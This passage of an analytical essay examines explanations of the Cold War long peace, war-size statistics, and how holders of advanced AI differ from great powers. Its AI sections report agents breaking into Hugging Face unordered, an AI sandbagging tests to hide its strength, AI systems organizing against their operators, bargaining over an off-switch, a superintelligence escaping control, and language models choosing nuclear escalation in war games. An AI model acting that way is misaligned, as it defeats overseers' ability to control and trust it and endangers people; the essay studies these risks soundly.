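|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | Several | Two | One at first, now disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | None until 1945 | Both superpowers from 1949 | Nine states |
| Strongest states content with their borders | Several were not | Mostly | Mostly, except Russia |
| Democracy and trade | Shrank in the 1930s | Spread in the Western bloc | Spread further, with recent setbacks |
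| Memory of a world war | Of the first | Of both | Fading |
| Central wars | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row changes between the first two columns, so comparing the Cold War with the years before it can't show which change mattered. After 1991 the number of great powers changed again, most of the other conditions lasted, and there was still no central war. This slightly favours the other explanations, but it isn't a fair test of Waltz's, because a war between great powers can't happen if there is only one.

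Democracy and trade could explain why France and Germany stopped fighting each other. Jervis (2002), in *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace*, describes the United States, Western Europe and Japan as a security community, Deutsch's term for a group of countries among which war is unthinkable. Some scholars credit this peace to changed ideas, others to democracy and economic interest, and others to nuclear weapons and American dominance. Jervis credits the high cost of war, the gains from peace and the values these countries share. Democracy and trade do much less to explain why the two superpowers avoided war with each other, since the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy and traded very little with the United States. Gaddis thought the lack of trade helped, because it gave them less to quarrel about.

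Nuclear weapons are the main rival to bipolarity as an explanation for peace between the superpowers. Waltz replied that bipolarity came first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so for four years there were two great powers but not two opposed nuclear forces, and they didn't fight. But four years of peace are weak evidence. Even at the rate Motin gives for multipolar Europe, one central war every 39 years, the chance of getting through any four years without one is 90%. Over the period to the mid-1950s, when Soviet bombers were beginning to threaten American cities, the chance is still 77%. The United States also had the bomb throughout, and the Soviet Union was recovering from a war that had killed more than 20 million of its people.

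A common definition of a great power makes the effects of bipolarity and nuclear weapons even harder to separate. Motin adopts Mearsheimer's rule that in the nuclear age a great power must have a second-strike capability, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1949. By that rule, the Soviet Union did not become a pole until it could deter, so bipolarity can't have come before mutual deterrence. By 1990, Waltz himself was crediting the peace to both bipolarity and nuclear weapons.

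Gaddis accepted several of the rival explanations and never chose between them. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he wrote that the bipolar structure tends to induce caution and restraint. He also credited nuclear weapons, the spy satellites that let each side check what the other was doing, and unwritten rules such as staying out of the other's sphere of influence.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the post-war world might have turned out much the same without the bomb. His first reason was the memory of the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people, mostly with conventional weapons. He also argued that the two superpowers were content with what they had won, and that Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over invading strong countries. Finally, he argued that leaders on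 both sides believed a small conflict could easily grow into one they would find intolerable, with or without nuclear weapons.

The First World War was terrible too, but its memory didn't prevent the second. Mueller's explanation is that most countries learned the lesson, but Germany and Japan still wanted territory. He thought a second world war would probably never have happened if Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only countries able to start one. This implies that four great powers would probably have kept the peace, so Mueller's argument challenges Waltz as much as it challenges believers in nuclear deterrence.

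Churchill, among others, thought that only the American bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Mueller replied that Stalin would have feared American factories anyway. A Soviet Union that had overrun Western Europe would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from mobilising and wearing it down. Stalin knew what American factories could produce, because during the war the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and enough food to give every Soviet soldier more than half a pound a day.

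Mueller is persuasive about the late 1940s, when few nuclear weapons existed, but less so about later decades. By then, leaders feared that a small conflict would escalate to a nuclear exchange, so it is hard to treat fear of escalation as a cause separate from nuclear weapons. Jervis replied at the time that the United States had come out of the Second World War richer and almost undamaged at home, which nobody could expect from a nuclear war.

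Richard Ned Lebow also disagreed with Waltz in *The long peace, the end of the cold war* (1994). He argued that the structure of the system doesn't determine what states do, because leaders who feared the consequences of anarchy set out to change it. His examples are the Soviet Union's decision to give up its empire and the security community of democratic industrial states, in which he listed 26 countries. That community formed inside one of the two blocs and under American protection, so bipolarity may have helped to create it. But the peace among its members no longer needs two superpowers. Mearsheimer warned in 1990 that Europe would become more dangerous once the Cold War ended, yet no two of Lebow's 26 countries have fought each other since.

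### The chance of a long peace

These arguments assume that the long peace needs a special explanation. If central wars occur at random at a constant average rate of one every 39 years, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/39). Even if Europe's old rate of war had continued after 1945, there would have been a 31% chance of no central war in the 46 years to 1991.

This limits how much the Cold War can tell us. If bipolarity made central war impossible, the probability of peace was 100%. If the rate of war stayed the same, it was 31%. The peace therefore favours the first theory by about 3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 76%, and someone who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against it should still put them at about 3 to 1 against. Few of Waltz's followers would say that bipolarity makes war impossible. If it only halves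 the rate, the peace favours it by 1.8 to 1.

The Cold War gives the same 3 to 1 support to the theory that nuclear weapons make central war impossible and to the theory that the memory of 1945 prevented it, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the chance of no central war is 12.5%, or one in eight. That is better evidence that something changed, but 35 of those years came after the Soviet collapse. It therefore mostly supports causes that outlasted bipolarity, such as nuclear weapons. All these figures also depend on which earlier wars we use to set the rate:

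| Basis for the earlier rate | Years per war | Chance of none in 46 years | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motin's ten wars, 1556–1945 | 39 | 31% | 12.5% |
| The two world wars, 1816–1945 | 65 | 49% | 29% |
| The five wars on Wright's shortest list | 78 | 55% | 35% |

On the second or third basis, a peaceful Cold War was about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Countries that have just fought a ruinous war are in no condition to start another, so the first years after 1945 were probably safer than average whatever the number of great powers. That would make the peace less surprising. But if the rate had been rising before 1945, the peace would be more surprising. Two central wars in 31 years might reflect a higher rate or a chance cluster, and two wars are too few to tell which.

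The count of zero central wars since 1945 is also open to some doubt. Four of the five states that the Correlates of War project lists as major powers in 1950 fought in Korea: the United States, Britain and France on one side and China on the other. If a central war only had to involve most of the great powers, Korea would qualify, and one war in 46 years is close to the 1.2 expected at the old rate. Motin's definition also requires that the survival of a great power could have been at stake. Britain and France sent small contingents, and none of the four was close to collapse, so leaving Korea out is reasonable, but the Cold War count of zero depends on that judgement.

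### How unusual was it?

Published estimates of how likely the long peace was differ widely. Levy estimated from the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without a war among the leading states was about 0.5%. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, put the chance of a similar peace at between a third and a half.

Much of the gap comes from what they counted. Levy compared a rate for wars among all the great powers with a peace between just two of them. His list, as Goldstein reports, has 64 wars between great powers, or about one every seven or eight years, which makes any 44-year peace look very unlikely. Siverson and Ward point out that the United States and the Soviet Union (or Russia) had not fought a war with each other since 1789, although for long periods they had shared a border, disputed territory or lacked trade. If China counts as a major power, the Korean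 War broke the peace in 1950.

Siverson and Ward's method has the opposite fault. They took every pair of major powers since 1816 and counted the 42-year stretches in which the pair stayed at peace. They found 881 in 2,660 pair-years of peace, which gives their figure of a third. The stretches overlap, so Britain and France, at peace with each other for 125 years, account for 84 of them. The figure also describes one pair of countries, whereas peace among the major powers requires every pair to stay at peace at once.

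Their comparison with the years before 1914 is more useful. The major powers formed about 20 pairs on average between 1871 and 1913, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000. Each period had one war between major powers, the Russo-Japanese War in the first and the Korean War in the second. Because more pairs could have fought in the earlier period, its peace was more remarkable. That peace held in a multipolar world without nuclear weapons, but it ended in the First World War. An observer in 1913 who concluded from four quiet decades that the system was safe would have had about as much evidence as Waltz had in 1979.

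### A few wars with most of the deaths

Counting central wars ignores their size, and wars vary in size far more than most things people measure. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

Lewis Richardson found in the 1940s that war sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). A smaller α means that huge wars are less rare. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, about 30% of the wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size. Of the wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about 9% kill at least a million and 2.6%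 kill at least ten million.

Clauset illustrates this by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of them would pass thousands of tiny people and conclude that people are small, until a single giant greatly raised the average.

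When α is below 2, the theoretical average number of deaths per war is infinite, and the average in a real record jumps whenever a new very large war occurs. For α = 1.53, total deaths in all wars are on average only about twice the deaths in the largest one, however many wars are counted. The record since 1945 looks mild. The 38 wars between states that began between 1946 and 2007 killed about 3.5 million people in battle, roughly a fifth as many as the Second World War.

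Averages of war deaths by polarity therefore depend on a few events. Mearsheimer's figure of 27 million deaths under unbalanced multipolarity comes almost entirely from three wars. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in a nuclear war, bipolarity would have the worst average of any system, although the number of great powers and scholars' accounts of their incentives would be the same. Counting how often wars begin avoids this problem, but it gives the invasion of Hungary the same weight as the Second World War.

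Clauset, Walter and colleagues asked how a few wars become so large. They used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. A war can become large by starting large, lasting long or escalating, and they found that escalation is essential, since length alone is only weakly related to size. A war that kills 5,000 people a year for three years would kill 15,000, but if it killed 5,000 in the first year and deaths rose tenfold each year, it would kill 555,000.

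A conflict was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but the study found a persistent risk of further escalation in wars between states. The evidence on wars between states is thin, with 97 yearly changes from 18 wars. All of it comes from after 1945, so it can't show whether escalation was more likely in multipolar systems. But it fits Wayman's finding that polarity had more to do with how large wars became than with how often they began.

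### Has war declined?

If war had become rarer or smaller since 1945 for reasons unrelated to polarity, comparisons between the Cold War and earlier periods would be misleading. Statisticians have argued for about a decade over whether such a decline has occurred, mostly using the same 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether an unchanging process could have produced the record of interstate wars. As his 2019 chapter explains, he kept the dates on which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes. He did this many times and checked how often the simulated histories contained a peace like the one after 1945. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people, as a quarter of the wars did.

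| | Large wars | Years per large war | Chance of a run at least this extreme with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 | 11% |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 | 62% |

Most of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the years after 1940. Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars* (2018), a news report on the study. If nothing has changed, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

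This doesn't show that war has not declined, because a test that needs another century of data to detect a change can't rule one out now. Clauset acknowledges this and concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic. His data on large wars also include many without a great power on both sides, so more wars elsewhere could hide a real fall in wars between great powers. He raises this possibility, noting that wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia while Europe was at peace.

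The choice between total deaths and deaths per head also matters. World population has grown about eightfold since the early nineteenth century, so if wars stay the same size, they kill a shrinking share of humanity. Clauset prefers totals, because dividing by world population amounts to assuming that more Canadians would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. That is a good reason to use totals when studying what produces wars, but the rate per head is still the better measure of a person's odds of dying in one.

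Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion to Clauset's in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), using conflicts over the last 2,000 years. Because no war can kill more people than are alive, they adjusted the power law to give a finite average. They estimated that the true average was well above the average of the recorded wars, since a record without the largest possible wars makes war look less deadly than it is. They found no trend in the time between very large conflicts.

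In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how likely a conflict is to grow. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but saw no downward trend over the last two centuries and no fall in the tendency to escalate. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University reports his estimate that if wars continue at 50 a century, there is about a 13% chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. That implies that about one war in 360 would be that deadly.

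Two papers from 2026 point the other way. *Pi-Change* applies a method for finding when a data series changes character to conflicts with at least 1,000 combat deaths from 1816 to 2007, and its result supports the long peace. But the method starts from a prior belief about when changes happened, and the paper set that belief at 1914 and 1939, dates that were already suspected. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* also finds a date after which the sizes of the 95 wars follow a different pattern. To locate the date more precisely, it adds data on how often books use the term "anti-war", which means assuming that attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same time. The paper rightly calls this a strong assumption, since opinion could easily shift years before or after the wars do.

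These results conflict with Clauset's less than they seem to. He asked whether an unchanging process could plausibly have produced the record, while the 2026 papers estimated where a change would fit best if there was one. With so few large wars, the evidence can favour a decline while the absence of one remains plausible. Neither approach tests the effect of polarity. A change around 1945 would fit bipolarity, nuclear weapons and the memory of the Second World War equally well.

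### Wars that would leave no record

Scholars can study only systems that left survivors. Before 1945 this hardly mattered, because no war could have killed everybody. But a large enough nuclear war might have left no political scientists to count the Cold War as a system that ended in a great war.

*What Are the Odds* (2018) examines whether the world survived the Cold War because deterrence made nuclear war very unlikely or mainly because of good luck. Survival alone does little to settle the question. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 46 years would have been 63%, and at 2% a year it would have been 39%, so survival doesn't rule out either level of risk.

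The absence of a war that would have killed everyone is not evidence that the risk was low, because anyone alive to check would see a peaceful record however high the risk had been. Most imaginable nuclear wars would have left many people alive, so this bias affects the record only for the very worst wars, which would also matter most in any comparison of deaths. Near misses are better evidence, since people live to describe them. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships were harassing his boat. Each such story lowers confidence that bipolarity or deterrence had made war nearly impossible, although historians can't use these stories to calculate an annual probability of war without guessing how close each one came.

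*Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay that strongly defends deterrence, argues that the peace nuclear threats produced is real but can't be expected to last indefinitely. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026 would be 44%, and for two centuries 13%.

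## Where holders of advanced AI would differ from great powers

The historical findings are about states that had armies and territory and mostly controlled both. Explanations of why those states did or didn't fight rely on conditions that may not hold when states, companies or AI systems have advanced AI. The table lists seven of these conditions and how well each type of holder meets them.

| Condition | What depends on it | States | Companies | AI systems |
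|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each holder acts as one and controls its forces | Deterrence, bargaining, restraint of allies | Mostly, if they control their AI | Partly, under a government | Unknown |
| Rivals can judge each other's strength | Agreement on who would win | Less well than with armies | Less well than with armies | Worst |
| Power shifts slowly | Peaceful adjustment to decline | In doubt | In doubt | Least likely |
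| A lead lasts | Dominance by one holder | Months in AI models, perhaps longer in armed forces | Months | Unknown |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Nuclear deterrence | Probably, for nuclear states | No arsenal | No arsenal |
| Nobody can enforce promises | Commitment problems | True now, but AI chips might change it | Courts enforce many promises | True now |
| Conquest pays | Wars for territory, two powers ganging up on a third | Rarely, against nuclear states | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper |

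These entries are judgements, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

### Who the actor is

Theories of polarity treat a great power as a single actor whose forces do what it decides. A superpower can restrain an ally, or secure peace with a concession, only if its leaders can keep their promises. Among holders of advanced AI, states fit this description best, as long as they control their AI.

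Companies fit the great-power model less well, because companies in the same country have a government above them. American courts can enforce a contract between two American companies, and the American government can regulate, tax or seize either one. Five American companies with advanced AI would therefore be part of one pole as long as the government could overrule them.

AI systems are the hardest to count, because a thousand copies of one model might act as one party or as a thousand. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes how they might come to act together, first by striking against the companies that use them, then by pooling money for research, taking votes, and eventually setting up police forces and taxes. He doesn't think they would need a government to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars.

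There is some evidence that holders don't always control their AI. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being ordered to. If one country's agents did the same to another country's power grid, the victim might have only hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Governments have faced a similar problem with disobedient officers, but AI agents, unlike officers, may be able to copy themselves.

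Control could also pass to one person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 of coups in which a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal only to that person.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers a more extreme failure, in which a superintelligence escapes human control and dominates everyone. A world that began with several holders would then have only one, and the record of Europe's great powers would be little help in understanding it. The paper argues that this could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

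### How well rivals can measure each other

In the bargaining models, two governments that agree on who would probably win a war can usually settle without one. Past governments could at least count ships and divisions. *Triple Risk* notes that nobody can count AI this way, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Goldstein adds that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. A government may not even know its own strength, because an enemy could have secretly broken into its networks before a crisis.

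Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks.) Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, so a fast and open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because rivals cut corners on safety, as he says companies already do. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, and the collection's editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely.

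In a chapter of the same collection, James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining model, suggests that cyberattacks could make war slightly less likely by creating doubt. If each side might have broken into the other's systems, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, so a complicated attack looks riskier.

This fits his earlier model, in which uncertainty that both sides share doesn't cause war, but private information can. AI developers have plenty of private information, because anyone can test a model that a company sells, but only the company knows what it is holding back. An AI system that was itself a holder might deliberately do badly on tests, making its strength even harder to judge.

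### How fast power shifts

In Powell's preventive-war example, the declining country attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose that a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If one of two equal countries triples its strength while the other stands still, the other's chance falls from 50% to 25%, a drop that exactly matches Powell's threshold. A country that gains 10% a year on its rival needs about 12 years to triple its relative strength, which leaves plenty of time for new bargains, while a country whose relative strength doubles every year needs 19 months.

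Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to produce fast shifts. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly do the research that produces the next generation. Using AI for this research could accelerate growth, because each improvement would speed up the next.

Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously. *Triple Risk* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The paper also suggests that using AI coding agents to build new AI may be an early stage of this feedback loop. That is fairly weak evidence, since writing code is only part of AI research, and faster coding won't help much if a laboratory is short of chips.

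Better AI also would not reliably improve its holder's odds in a war. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that even a much smarter army would depend on how fast it could replace its losses. Both arguments apply less to cyberattacks, which need no factories, and Weisiger thinks cyber conflict is where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin.

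Companies can overtake each other much faster than countries can, but they don't fight wars. Fear of falling behind mostly leads them to cut corners, which worries Brundage.

### How long a lead lasts

Theories about a single dominant power assume that its lead lasts long enough to matter. If rivals match every new AI model within weeks, nobody can use a lead to dominate, and nobody has much reason to attack to prevent domination.

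Measured leads in AI are short. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Shortly afterwards, it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Both cover only released models, so a leader's real advantage may be larger.

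A lag of several months matters more when the leader is improving faster. The table shows how many times stronger the leader would be than the follower if both improved at the same rate.

| The leader's strength doubles every | Three-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 5.0 |

If AI progress is slow, a seven-month lag hardly matters. But if strength doubled every three months, the same lag would make the leader five times as strong as the follower, well beyond the factor of three in the earlier example. So a short lead is reassuring only if AI doesn't speed up AI research.

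Stealing a model could end a lead overnight, and *Triple Risk* notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage brief. But a stolen model needs chips to run on, which can't be copied over a network. A country with many more chips could run more copies of the same model, so its lead in usable AI could outlast its lead in models.

Weisiger expects that the first country to use AGI will gain less on the battlefield than people think, because every innovation prompts a response. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and simple netting. He thinks a military with AGI would pull further ahead of weak opponents but gain much less against an advanced military that doesn't use AGI.

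### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Fearon's chapter is mostly about nuclear weapons, and he argues that AI won't undo their main effect. To undo that effect, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks neither is likely.

A surprise attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is only 37%. At 99.9% per weapon, the chance rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing a city or more. Fearon also doubts that AI could estimate the real odds, because there would be no data from earlier attempts.

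He then imagines a series of threats and asks how a state might respond:

- If AI could take over the computers that control a rival's weapons, the rival could disconnect them from outside networks.
- If AI could shoot down every missile, the rival could smuggle small warheads into the attacker's country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.
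- If AI could brainwash the officers who control the weapons, Fearon has no answer, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

Russia is already working on a response to missile defence. Its nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon is meant to travel long distances under water, where missile defences can't stop it.

If Fearon is right, a large lead in AI would not let its owner conquer a nuclear state. He compares war before 1945 to wrestling, in which size and skill decide the winner, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces protect it from invasion by much richer countries. Weisiger reaches the same conclusion. Both reason from past weapons, and neither can test the argument.

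Most of the objections concern timing and belief. Countermeasures take time to build, so a sudden advance could leave a rival exposed for months or years. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government might also attack because it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail, and Brundage warns that such a government could feel it had to strike first. Fearon accepts that AI could set off a costly arms race and make leaders more nervous in a crisis, but he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely because few leaders would see it as worth the risk.

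His argument covers only nuclear-armed states. Deterring an AI system would be harder, because nuclear threats work mainly by endangering people in cities, and an AI system may have no population of its own. People could threaten the data centres it runs on, but they probably depend on those data centres too.

Deterrence also does little against individuals and small groups. Fearon is more worried about them than about great powers, because AGI could help them make biological or chemical weapons. He writes that if everyone could design a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

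### Whether AI could make promises verifiable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, think AI makes it harder to check whether states keep their promises. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to check compliance. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable.

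Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor could confirm that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the second processor would erase the keys that show its reports are genuine.

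The chips could also enforce rules. A group of states could jointly control the settings, and a chip might stop working unless it received an approved update every three months or so. For the declining country in a preventive-war problem, this would be more useful than a promise, because an enforced limit on training could slow its rival's growth in strength.

Nobody has built such a system at the scale an agreement between states would need. The cases would have to withstand tampering by governments with large budgets and physical possession of the chips. Petrie and colleagues also say that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests, and that proving a military drone contains an approved chip would be very difficult. The scheme would apply only to AI that runs on chips of this kind, so a state with enough other chips could ignore it.

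Companies in the same country need such devices less, because they already have courts. For AI systems, the most important promises may be the hardest to agree on. Goldstein's example is an off-switch, which gives people power over an AI system, so any bargain to install or remove one changes the balance of power between them. He thinks a right to self-improvement would be equally hard to divide, because even limited self-improvement would shift some power.

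### Whether conquest pays

Many historical wars were for territory, and the models in which two powers gang up on a third assume that the winners absorb what they take. Fearon thinks AI will probably make conquest harder, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting make them easier to hit. He makes an exception for disputed land on the edges of larger countries, where the first army to use a new technology may gain an advantage. For example, drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI might help China in an attack on Taiwan.

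Weisiger doubts that even a decisive victory would be worth much. The United States had more than enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He expects people under occupation to dismiss friendly messages as AI propaganda, which could harden their resistance. He doesn't discuss whether AI could do the work of the police and officials that an occupier usually lacks. If it could, occupation might become much cheaper.

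If two countries steal a third country's AI model, the third still has the model, whereas it would lose any provinces they seized. Two powers that want a third's AI can therefore get it without destroying that country, which gives them less reason to gang up on it than in Schweller's example.

Holders of advanced AI may still want to destroy a rival's chips and data centres to stop it from getting ahead. The motive for war would then be fear of a power shift, and the gains from conquest would matter less.

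### Smaller wars

Most writing on AI and war is about the United States and China. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars deserve more attention, partly because they can draw in great powers. One of their models multiplies four quantities: the number of smaller conflicts, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody stops.

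Suppose there are 65 conflicts a year, as there were in 2025. If great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 1% of those escalate, and diplomats stop 90% of the escalations, the model gives 0.0065 great-power wars a year, or one about every 150 years. If diplomats stop only 80%, the rate doubles. Apart from the 65, these numbers are invented, but they show why small changes in crisis management could greatly change the rate of great-power war.

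Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken crisis management. When the Cold War superpowers backed opposite sides in a conflict, they usually had hours to decide what to do, could talk to each other, and could restrain the forces they supported. Autonomous AI weapons could leave less time to decide and make it harder for a state to restrain the forces it supports. But AI might also help governments check what is happening in a crisis.

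Smaller wars could also speed up an AI arms race, because armies test new systems in them. A government losing a war might use AI it doesn't trust because it has few other options. Kempkey and colleagues call this last idea speculative.

They draw conclusions about the direction of these effects, not their size, and don't estimate the risk of great-power war itself. But the argument does bear on polarity, because in Monteiro's account small states had no second great power to turn to under unipolarity. If several states held advanced AI, small states might have a choice of patrons again, which would protect some of them but also connect their quarrels to those of the great powers.

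### War between people and AI systems

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between humanity and AI systems that have different goals and roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems, because a party that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain.

He thinks two such parties would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and they might fight mostly over computers and information. Biological weapons, for example, would do nothing to an AI system. People might also refuse to believe that AI systems could fight, and someone who is certain of winning sees no reason to offer a compromise.

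His most original point is that a war with AI systems may be harder to limit once it starts. Enemies often stop at obvious limits, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, even without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling called these limits focal points. They work partly because each side has similar things to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. If they spared human cities, it is unclear what people would spare in return.

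Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If one holds back and the other doesn't, the side that holds back gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is best for both, but each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The sides can't easily be that confident without a shared stopping place.

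He suggests improving the measurement of AI abilities, capping their growth, and giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic politics. The last two proposals are risky if he is wrong about AI systems' goals. Territory might create a focal point, but it would also give a hostile AI system a base.

### Language models as players in war games

The only direct data on AI as a strategic actor come from games in which language models make the decisions. In an early set of these games, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in total.

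None of the models showed a significant fall in escalation over time, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces, although the game rewarded disarmament in other ways. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a model without the usual safety training, which chose them for about 7% of its actions. The instructions gave some nations conflicting goals, which probably made escalation more likely. Every simulation had eight nations, so the results can't show whether the number of nations mattered.

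Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis between two sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. Both sides chose their moves at the same time and could announce one thing and do another.

| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
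|---|---|---|---|
| Made a nuclear threat or show of force | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with 14 appearances for each model, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

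GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. If governments came to believe that whoever built superintelligence first would win for good, they might feel they faced a similar deadline.

Other recent studies also give models a role in a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (October 2025) simulates six fictional nations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes nine rounds of history and asks a model to choose the tenth move, to test how the language it works in affects its choice. The model has no live opponent, so the design tests its advice in one situation, not how a rivalry develops.

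*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and Russia in a dispute over Greenland. In its main sample, a version with Russia as a spoiler escalated less, which would fit the old idea that an outside threat holds allies together.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of the number of sides directly. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another player attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every type, 320 in total.

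| Type of game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two sides | 65% |
| Three sides | 81.3% |
| Two sides, with a known last round | 100% |
| Two sides, with public messages | 42.5% |

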